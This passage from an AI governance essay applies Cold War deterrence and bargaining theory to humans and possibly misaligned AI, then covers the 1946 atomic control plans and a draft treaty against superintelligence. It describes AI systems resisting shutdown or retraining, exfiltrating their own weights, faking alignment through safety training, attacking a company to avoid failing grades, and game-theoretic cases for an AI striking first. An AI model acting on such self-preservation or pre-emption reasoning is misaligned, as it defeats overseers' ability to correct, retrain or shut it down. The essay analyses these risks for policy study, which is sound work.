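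The three authors are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that an agreement could last, because better algorithms may eventually let many people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research. No state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling such systems. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons.

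In the game above, sharing safety research can leave both states worse off. If they are already racing, both gain from any fall in p. But if they are holding back because p is 0.2, and shared research lowers it to 0.1, each will be tempted to race again, and both may end up with 2.5 instead of 6. Locks on Soviet bombs did not have this drawback, because they did not make the Soviet Union more eager to use the bombs. States that share methods for controlling AI may therefore need to agree beforehand on what they will still not build once the methods improve.

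## Deterring or bargaining with the AI system itself

Once an AI system is running on machines that its makers do not control, threatening the government that let them build it achieves little. The remaining option is to threaten the system or offer it something. Strategists in Washington needed to know that Soviet leaders had aims, foresaw consequences and chose accordingly, but not whether they were good or wise. If an AI system also has aims, foresees consequences and chooses accordingly, some of the theory developed for dealing with Soviet leaders may apply to it.

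### Why rational enemies fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why wars happen. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer a settlement that roughly matches the likely result of fighting.

His example is a dispute over $100. A war costs each side $20, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both than fighting. More generally, if side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

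p − a and p + b

This gap is the bargaining range, and it exists whenever war is costly. Explaining war therefore means identifying what stops the two sides from finding a deal in that range or keeping one. Fearon gives three possible answers.

The first is private information. Each side knows things about its strength that the other does not, and has reasons to hide them or bluff. If both sides in the example are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about half. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

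Second, a deal may exist that both sides prefer to war, but one of them would have a reason to break it later and nobody could enforce it. Third, the stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes want the same throne. Fearon finds this last explanation less convincing, because governments can usually add money to a deal or trade one issue for another.

### Applying the theory to AI

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this account in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) to AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. He assumes that both sides act rationally and still finds a significant chance of war, which he defines broadly as any large, sustained and violent conflict over some goal. The AI systems would not need a government to fight one, since most wars today are civil wars.

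Private information would be a serious problem. A score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to the odds of winning a conflict, there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and biological weapons don't affect software. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could win, and so see no reason to offer it anything.

Goldstein's second worry is that AI would be getting stronger while the two sides negotiated. Suppose people and the AI are competing for $100 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side $20 once. The AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent now and will be 90 per cent after the first year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480. If they wait, they can get at most $100 in the first year. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 900 − 20 = $790 from fighting over the remaining $900, so it would accept no less, leaving people at most $110.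 Waiting would therefore bring people at most $210, so they fight now. Both sides would do better with an even split of all ten years, but nobody could make the AI honour it once it was stronger.

An off switch raises the same difficulty, because a system that agrees to one weakens itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next dispute. I think the switch fits Fearon's second answer better than it fits indivisibility, because people could offer the system something in return for the switch, but the system would then have to trust them not to use it.

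Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies hold back at lines both can recognise, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons, and each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of our cities. He suggests creating symmetry artificially, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. These ideas follow from the theory, in which restraint depends on each side being able to threaten something the other wants to keep.

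### Giving the system something to lose

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for something that an AI would want to keep. They model people and AI systems as two players, where attacking means permanently disabling the other side. For people, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
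|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with further punishment does not change this, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it cannot expect anything worse.

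A legal right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. It transfers value from people to the AI, so people always have a reason to withdraw it, and the AI would know that. It also works only for some payoffs. With the payoffs above, people could give the AI 1,500 of their 5,000, enough to make obedience better for it than war. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

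Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a small bargain like this, but not a promise not to overthrow the human race. In their model each side gains 3 from each trade, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems full privacy or let them copy or improve themselves freely. The law could also stop recognising the contracts of an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous.

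Their arithmetic leaves out the chance that the trading will stop. They say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, which is too optimistic. If every trade has the same chance h of being the last, the expected total gain is 3/h, which exceeds 5,000 only when h is below 0.06 per cent. Peace therefore depends on how many trades the two sides can make before someone retires the model. At one trade a day, the relationship would have to last more than four and a half years on average, and companies usually replace their models sooner than that. At one trade a minute, it would have to last little more than a day.

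It also depends on people having something to sell, since an AI that had seized the data centres would not need to buy computing time. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to people, but they admit that these rights will do little good if that stops being true. Even in their best case, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

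### Who moves first

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk had focused on a system that carries out its instructions in a disastrous, unforeseen way, and had neglected the possibility that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the resulting trap, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects people to shut it down, and both may have a reason to strike first even though they would rather cooperate.

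Such a system would not need anything like a fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it is still running.

Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $40, and any split that gives both sides more than that is safe. If the first attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $60, and no split can give both sides that much. No safe split exists once the first attacker's chance of winning passes 70 per cent.

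Submarines and hardened silos gave the nuclear powers much less reason to strike first, because the weapons in them could survive an attack. The equivalent for an AI would be copies that nobody could switch off, which is what people most want to prevent. A company could more safely promise to store a retired model's weights instead of deleting them, so that the model loses less by being retired. Storage costs little, but the promise reassures only a system whose goals could still be achieved after a delay.

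No agent is known to have resisted an order to stop during the 2026 break-ins. The closest example of a pre-emptive move may come from a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, expecting its makers to retrain it, often tried to exfiltrate its own weights.

### Five conditions

Cold War theorists could assume several things about the Soviet government that may be false of an AI system. The evidence from current AI systems is mostly indirect, because researchers designed the experiments for other purposes.

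#### Stable goals

A threat makes an option less attractive given the recipient's goals, so it can work only if those goals last until the recipient decides. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted changes to their goals. In some, the goal came from the model's instructions, so a different prompt would have removed it. In others, models hid their goals during safety tests, which suggests that those goals were more durable.

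The Anthropic research model that broke off its attack also behaved inconsistently, since it usually carried on in re-runs. Threats might still change how likely such a system is to attack, but nobody could rely on them.

#### Something to lose

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face risked their own tasks to help the others, which a party guarding its own interests would not usually do. Threatening to end an agent's run would also do little to deter it when the run will soon end anyway.

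Many of those agents did treat a failing grade as a loss. Property rights would give an AI a more lasting stake, but only if it had a use for property, and a model trained to finish the task in front of it may have none.

#### An identifiable party

In 1962 Kennedy could write to Khrushchev, who could order Soviet ships to turn round, but an AI model may be running in thousands of copies, none of which commands the others. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They think this is plausible if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, though they leave open how to count AI systems.

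OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face well, but many agents on the message board did not take part, so a deal with one copy would not have bound the others. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it hard to cooperate against us. This would make a joint attack less likely, but it would also mean that no one could accept a settlement for all of them.

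#### Receiving and believing a threat

Current models can understand a threat. In a 2024 study that both of Goldstein's papers cite, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most tests of working out what someone else believes.

It is harder to get a model to believe the threat. Testers often invent scenarios, so a model has good reason to think a threat or a generous offer is invented too, much as Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

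Even if an AI system believes a threat, the threat may not restrain it. Fear of being failed for cheating did not stop the Hugging Face agents, and many of them attacked because of it.

#### Promises that hold after retraining

A new government usually inherits its predecessor's treaties, but a developer can alter an AI model's weights at any time, and the altered model may not share the aims that led the old one to make a promise. A model that expects to be altered also has less reason to wait for rewards that only its successor would receive.

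An AI system's hidden aims may outlast its promises. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. The researchers found that such deception could survive safety training. Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, talked human players into alliances and then broke them. Breaking alliances is normal in that game, so Cicero's behavior is evidence of an ability to deceive more than a tendency to do so.

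Human promises to an AI system are no more reliable at present, because the law treats the system as its owner's property and the owner may delete it regardless of what anyone has promised it.

### Two objections

Many people would say that today's AI systems are products and cannot be parties to anything. Salib and Goldstein partly agree. They consider current AI too weak to be a rival, and wrote that people could instantly turn off a misbehaving GPT-4. The events of July showed that operators first have to know which system is misbehaving, but they did not show that any AI could fight a war.

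Their argument about future systems requires only behaviour that responds to incentives, not consciousness or moral status, and they note that the law already recognises contracts with corporations. I find the comparison with corporations weaker than it looks, because a fine deters a company through managers and shareholders who dislike losing money. Nobody has tested what the law can deter when no people are involved. The argument that law changes slowly is better, and is a good reason to study the question before such systems exist.

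Others will object that bargaining with a misaligned system legitimises a design failure that should be repaired, as stuck control rods in a reactor would be. Worse, a developer who could strike deals with the system might put off repairing it, and blame it when something went wrong.

Salib and Goldstein grant that it might be wise, if feasible, to forbid creating such systems until their makers can show that they are safe. Their proposal is for a world in which somebody builds one anyway. They also argue that owners would still want to fix any mismatch in goals, because an AI whose goals overlap 80 per cent with its owner's is worth much more to the owner than one whose goals overlap 40 per cent. This is true of everyday faults but less true of a rare and catastrophic one, which does the owner no harm until it happens and then mostly harms other people. Any law that let an AI sign contracts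 should therefore leave its developer's own liability intact.

### Stable goals and mere unreliability

Most of Fearon's reasoning applies to an AI system with stable goals, because it requires only preferences and expectations. But it is mainly a warning that bargaining could fail, since each side would struggle to judge the other's strength, the balance of power would keep shifting, and no court could enforce the main bargain. Threats of punishment would do little to deter a system that already expected to be shut down. It would be more useful to make an attack unlikely to succeed, and then to make cooperation worth more to the system than its remaining chance of success.

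Bargaining would also work only for a limited time, because a system has nothing to bargain with while people can easily control it and no need to bargain once it could easily overpower them. Salib and Goldstein expect the period in between to last a fairly long time. If abilities jump as suddenly as Goldstein fears in his other paper, that period could be short.

Almost none of deterrence and bargaining theory applies to a system that is merely unreliable. If an agent misreads its situation and does something harmful in one run out of every thousand, ten thousand runs will produce about ten incidents, whatever anyone has threatened. A barrier that stops nine in ten of them reduces that to about one. Retraining may also help, but it does so by repairing the system rather than by giving it a new reason to behave. Nuclear weapons engineers faced the same problem with lightning and plane crashes,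 which they solved with locks.

Current systems seem closer to the unreliable kind, although the Hugging Face agents did plan around a penalty they expected. An operator watching an agent misbehave often won't be able to tell which kind it is. A barrier strong enough to withstand a determined agent helps in either case, but an offer helps only if the agent can accept it, so barriers should come first.

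## International control over building, from the 1946 plans to a treaty against superintelligence

A system that nobody has built needs no barriers or bargains, so some proposals try to control the making of dangerous AI before anyone can own or use it. There is a nuclear precedent from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered on conditions to hand the technology to an international body.

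### The plan to own the dangerous work

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape its thinking. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, came out that March.

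The board thought that if every country developed atomic energy, inspections would not be enough to hold them to a promise not to make bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so governments would compete to build "peaceful" plants in case they later wanted to convert them. Inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions from work that looked the same either way. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and the board doubted that good scientists would spend their careers policing a field that other people were advancing.

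The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control

- the mining and refining of uranium and thorium,
- the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium,
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. Able people would want to work for the Authority because it would be at the front of the field. It would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants too and some time to respond.

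This plan made violations much easier to recognise. A country running its own enrichment plant would have broken the rules, so nobody would have to prove what its leaders intended to do with the uranium.

The board was too hopeful about where the line between safe and dangerous work lay. It expected engineers to "denature" plutonium, making it useless for bombs unless a country built a large plant to reverse the process. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with the kind of plutonium that power reactors produce. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the IAEA historian Röhrlich argues that technologies never come with such lines already drawn, and notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where the line was. People who say that nuclear technology had a clear boundary and AI has none are comparing AI with a technology whose boundary took decades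 to negotiate.

The board was also too pessimistic about inspection. Since the 1960s the IAEA has inspected national programmes under a system much like the one the board said could not work, and only a few countries have built the bomb.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added two conditions when he spoke on 14 June 1946. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Acheson later wrote that the language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to put the Russians off.

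Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later by proposing the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet government objected to foreigners owning and inspecting its industry, and to losing its veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually find a majority. On 1 July, with the talks under way, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll to see what it would do to warships. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

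In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe blame the failure on several things, which Hatz lists as growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy made it hard for officials to think the problem through and weakened the trust that an agreement needed. Boudreaux and colleagues give a simpler reason, that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

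The plan might have failed even without Baruch's changes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him letting an international body own Soviet uranium mines on any terms. But the sequence was a real obstacle, since the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its mines. Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful conclusion that the shock of the bomb led serious people between 1944 and 1951 to discuss ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

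That period did not last long enough. Röhrlich points out that governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Lilienthal's board had wanted.

### A danger that needed no enemy

Most nuclear fears in 1946 concerned what one government might do to another, but physicists had already worried about a disaster that could happen without any hostile decision. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction would spread around the world.

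Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen. The fullest account is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report known as LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it as radiation, mostly from electrons passing close to nuclei. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss, so the three physicists calculated a safety factor:

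safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

If the factor is above 1, the fire dies out. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses far more readily than anyone had reason to believe. Even so, the factor fell only to about 1.6 as the air got hotter, reaching that low at over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an atomic bomb. A bomb would also have to heat a very large volume of air to that temperature, and at that size another process would cool the air further.

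The margin was as low as 1.6 only under assumptions chosen to be unfavourable. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread. They added that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is dated August 1946, by which time the United States had already set off five atomic bombs. The scientists in charge of the project, working in secret under the army, had decided that the danger of igniting the atmosphere was small enough. Arthur Compton set his own limit of three chances in a million, though Bethe later insisted that ignition had been impossible and that odds never came into it. No parliament discussed the risk, and no other country had a say in a test that could, in principle, have killed its people.

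Even careful calculations can leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in the bomb was inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

#### Training without a calculation

A company about to train a large AI model cannot produce anything like LA-602. It knows how much computing power and data it will use, but there is no equation for calculating from those numbers what the model will do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. In his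 earlier essay for MIRI, Abecassis noted that developers have failed to predict even how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software.

For AI, people have opinions rather than a calculation. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a survey of guesses can be far too high or too low. But if the physicists of 1942 had guessed 10 per cent, it is hard to believe that anyone would have gone ahead with the test.

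An AI developer could fairly answer that any ignition of the atmosphere would have come without warning, while AI improves in steps. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, so people can study its mistakes before building the next one, as they did after the break-ins of 2026. This is a good argument for small steps, but it is less reassuring about large ones, because developers do not know the size of a step until they have taken it.

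### A draft treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues would ban the creation of superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that in advance, they limit things inspectors can count, mainly the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, but also the number of chips in one place, measured against the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia.

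| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together, or networked | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

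These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using those models.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model easily but would need years to train a banned one.

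#### Checking

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, with a technical body below it doing the daily work. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared sites and register them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips.

Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person, would have to approve the run in writing. Cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work would help inspectors check what chips were doing. Inspectors could also allow only slow cables between chips, because with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. The owner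 would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

#### Banning some research

The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are usually a bad idea, but they see no way round this one. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that now takes C operations would therefore take

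C ÷ 3^t

At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which 16 chips could do in a week. Limits on computing would soon be useless unless governments also limited research or monitored ordinary people's computers.

To check on research, officials would interview scientists, follow where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Before the war, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace's study of his effort found that it had at best limited success, Hatz reports.

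#### Enforcement and leaving

A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its AI hardware. Any member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

Leaving the proposed treaty would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member would give twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that time it would have to give up its larger chip clusters and chip-making machines or let inspectors destroy them. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms with North Korea in mind, but a government determined to leave might refuse to comply.

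The draft treaty would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but each would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, a weakness Baruch would have noticed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both powers use their own spies and satellites and by giving both of them everything the technical body learns.

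### The appeals of September 2026

Several public figures called for control over the building of AI in the weeks around the UN General Assembly of September 2026. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in TIME, argued that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That ban is arguably a closer precedent for a treaty against superintelligence than any nuclear agreement. In 1925 governments banned only the use of chemical weapons, and many went on stockpiling them. The convention of 1993 also banned making and keeping them, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of most of the declared production plants.

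A week later, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

Yoshua Bengio had told AFP that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). On 23 September he made his case to the Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, which he published the same day, begins with the uncontrolled agents of that summer. He asked the Council to agree that nobody, whether a firm or a government, should build AI capable of large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". He also wanted licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents.

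The words "safe to train" would require a developer to produce its equivalent of LA-602 before it started training. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can predict a model's abilities beforehand, no developer could do this by calculation. A regulator could still accept another kind of proof, such as a sealed test site that would hold the model even if it turned out to be dangerous. Bengio's rule would be stricter if regulators refused such proof.

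Insurance would help with ordinary accidents but probably not with the largest ones. When American power companies began building reactors in the 1950s, insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and Congress had to cap the industry's liability before construction could go ahead.

Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council at the same meeting, amid warnings that AI might soon improve itself and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio told the Council that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and he said they can. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but asked for practical solutions.

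### Where the use assumption is not needed

A ban on building does not depend on the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used, because it applies no matter who would do the harm or whether anyone would choose to. Lilienthal's board proposed forbidding national enrichment plants whatever their purpose. Scher and colleagues would likewise treat any unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

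They also meant the treaty to prevent accidents. They cite the protocol against blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon early, but point out that it is not designed to prevent anyone from making such a laser by mistake. Their draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

The ban rests on a related assumption, that people decide what to build. This holds well today, because a large training run takes thousands of chips and months of planning. It would hold less well if AI systems ran laboratories by themselves and started training runs that nobody had ordered. Monitoring chips would still help, because it would reveal a forbidden run whether a person or an AI started it.

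A ban on building does little about models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, and treaty members could keep running such models. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model because, they write, controlling how people use finished models would be much more intrusive. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI was not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so their treaty would probably need those intrusive controls from the start.

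### If an international body builds it

Lilienthal's board wanted an international authority to run the dangerous plants, and some people want the same for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control, though Hatz notes that they concede it would reduce states' sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Scher and colleagues suggest a global AI project under international monitoring, but only as one of the conditions for lifting the ban. The other conditions include a field of safety research with years of success.

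A joint project would remove a major reason for haste, because its members would not be racing each other. The project would mainly gain time for safety research that a company with competitors would skip. For example, if the chance of losing control of the first superintelligence were 20 per cent now and research halved it every ten years (both figures are invented), a project that waited 20 years would face a 5 per cent chance.

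Placing a site under international control would not make the AI system inside it any safer. The board of 1946 could worry about governments seizing a plant because plutonium cannot act on its own, but a superintelligence might itself seize the site. The board's remedy for seizure was to spread the sites among many countries, which would make matters worse for AI by putting copies of the model in more places.

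An international owner might even be worse at noticing trouble. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until critics persuaded Congress in 1974 to split the two jobs. A world authority that built the only advanced AI would have the same conflict of interest, and no rival laboratory or foreign regulator could contradict it.

Public ownership has already failed once to prevent this kind of accident. The AI agents that acted against outsiders in Britain's tests were run by a government institute dedicated to safety. The draft treaty's technical body would test models at its own sites, and could permit training above the treaty's limits when the purpose was safety evaluation. Both activities would need barriers as strong as those the body required of everyone else.

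### Objections and replies

#### Governments would cheat

Scher and colleagues think spies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their figures for the speed of 16 chips can be used to estimate what a hidden site of each size could do.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 |
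|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cheat could therefore exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks with a cluster that might escape notice. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, so exceeding it would not in itself be a disaster. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same cluster about three years, which gives whistleblowers and spies a fair chance of exposing it. These times assume 2025 methods, and secret improvements would shorten them. The table also covers only the first stage of a breach, since a government that openly left the treaty could use all its declared chips at once.

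A government that lost control of its secret AI system would be among the victims, as it would in an open race, but that deters only leaders who believe the danger is real.

#### The world would lose the benefits

The ban would leave existing models in use and exempt specialised systems such as those for medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that it would still mean giving up useful abilities, hurting industry and ending the American lead. But they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology.

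How long a halt is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would immediately halve the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then allow 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. By a rough calculation, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as about 27 years of delay would allow. If the delay removed only half of the risk, the break-even point would fall to about 13 years. On these assumptions, a halt of several decades could allow more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. Anyone who counts future generations, or who doubts that AI could halve deaths so quickly, would accept a much longer halt.

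#### It would concentrate power

A dictator could make good use of a body that tracks chips, watches scientists and can switch off data centres. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might give control of it to between one and ten people.

The reply is strong against the risk of a single company ruling the world, but weaker against the more ordinary complaint that the United States and China would run everything. The two could amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only make suggestions. The plan avoids Baruch's mistake of favouring one superpower over the other, but India or Brazil may think it repeats the mistake by favouring both superpowers over everyone else. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", which is hard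 to reconcile with an Executive Council of two members.

#### The danger may not be real

Röhrlich cites critics who see no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They contrast AI with the bomb, but she thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time thought they could not prevent that spread. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts have confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

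The experts have confirmed only break-ins, nothing near extinction, and the people behind the estimates of 10 per cent disagree widely. A government could reasonably prefer a treaty that takes effect only when the danger becomes clear. According to a TIME article on such a conditional treaty, many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable because the missing pieces of human-level AI may still be a long way off. Scher and colleagues reply that a conditional treaty requires somebody to recognise the dangerous model before it exists, which nobody can yet do. In the meantime, more chips would spread and more governments might build secret sites.

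Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign the treaty soon. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing, sharing the locations of large data centres, and research on chips that can report how they are being used. Governments that doubt the danger could take all of these steps without giving up much, and would have a working system of checks if they changed their minds.
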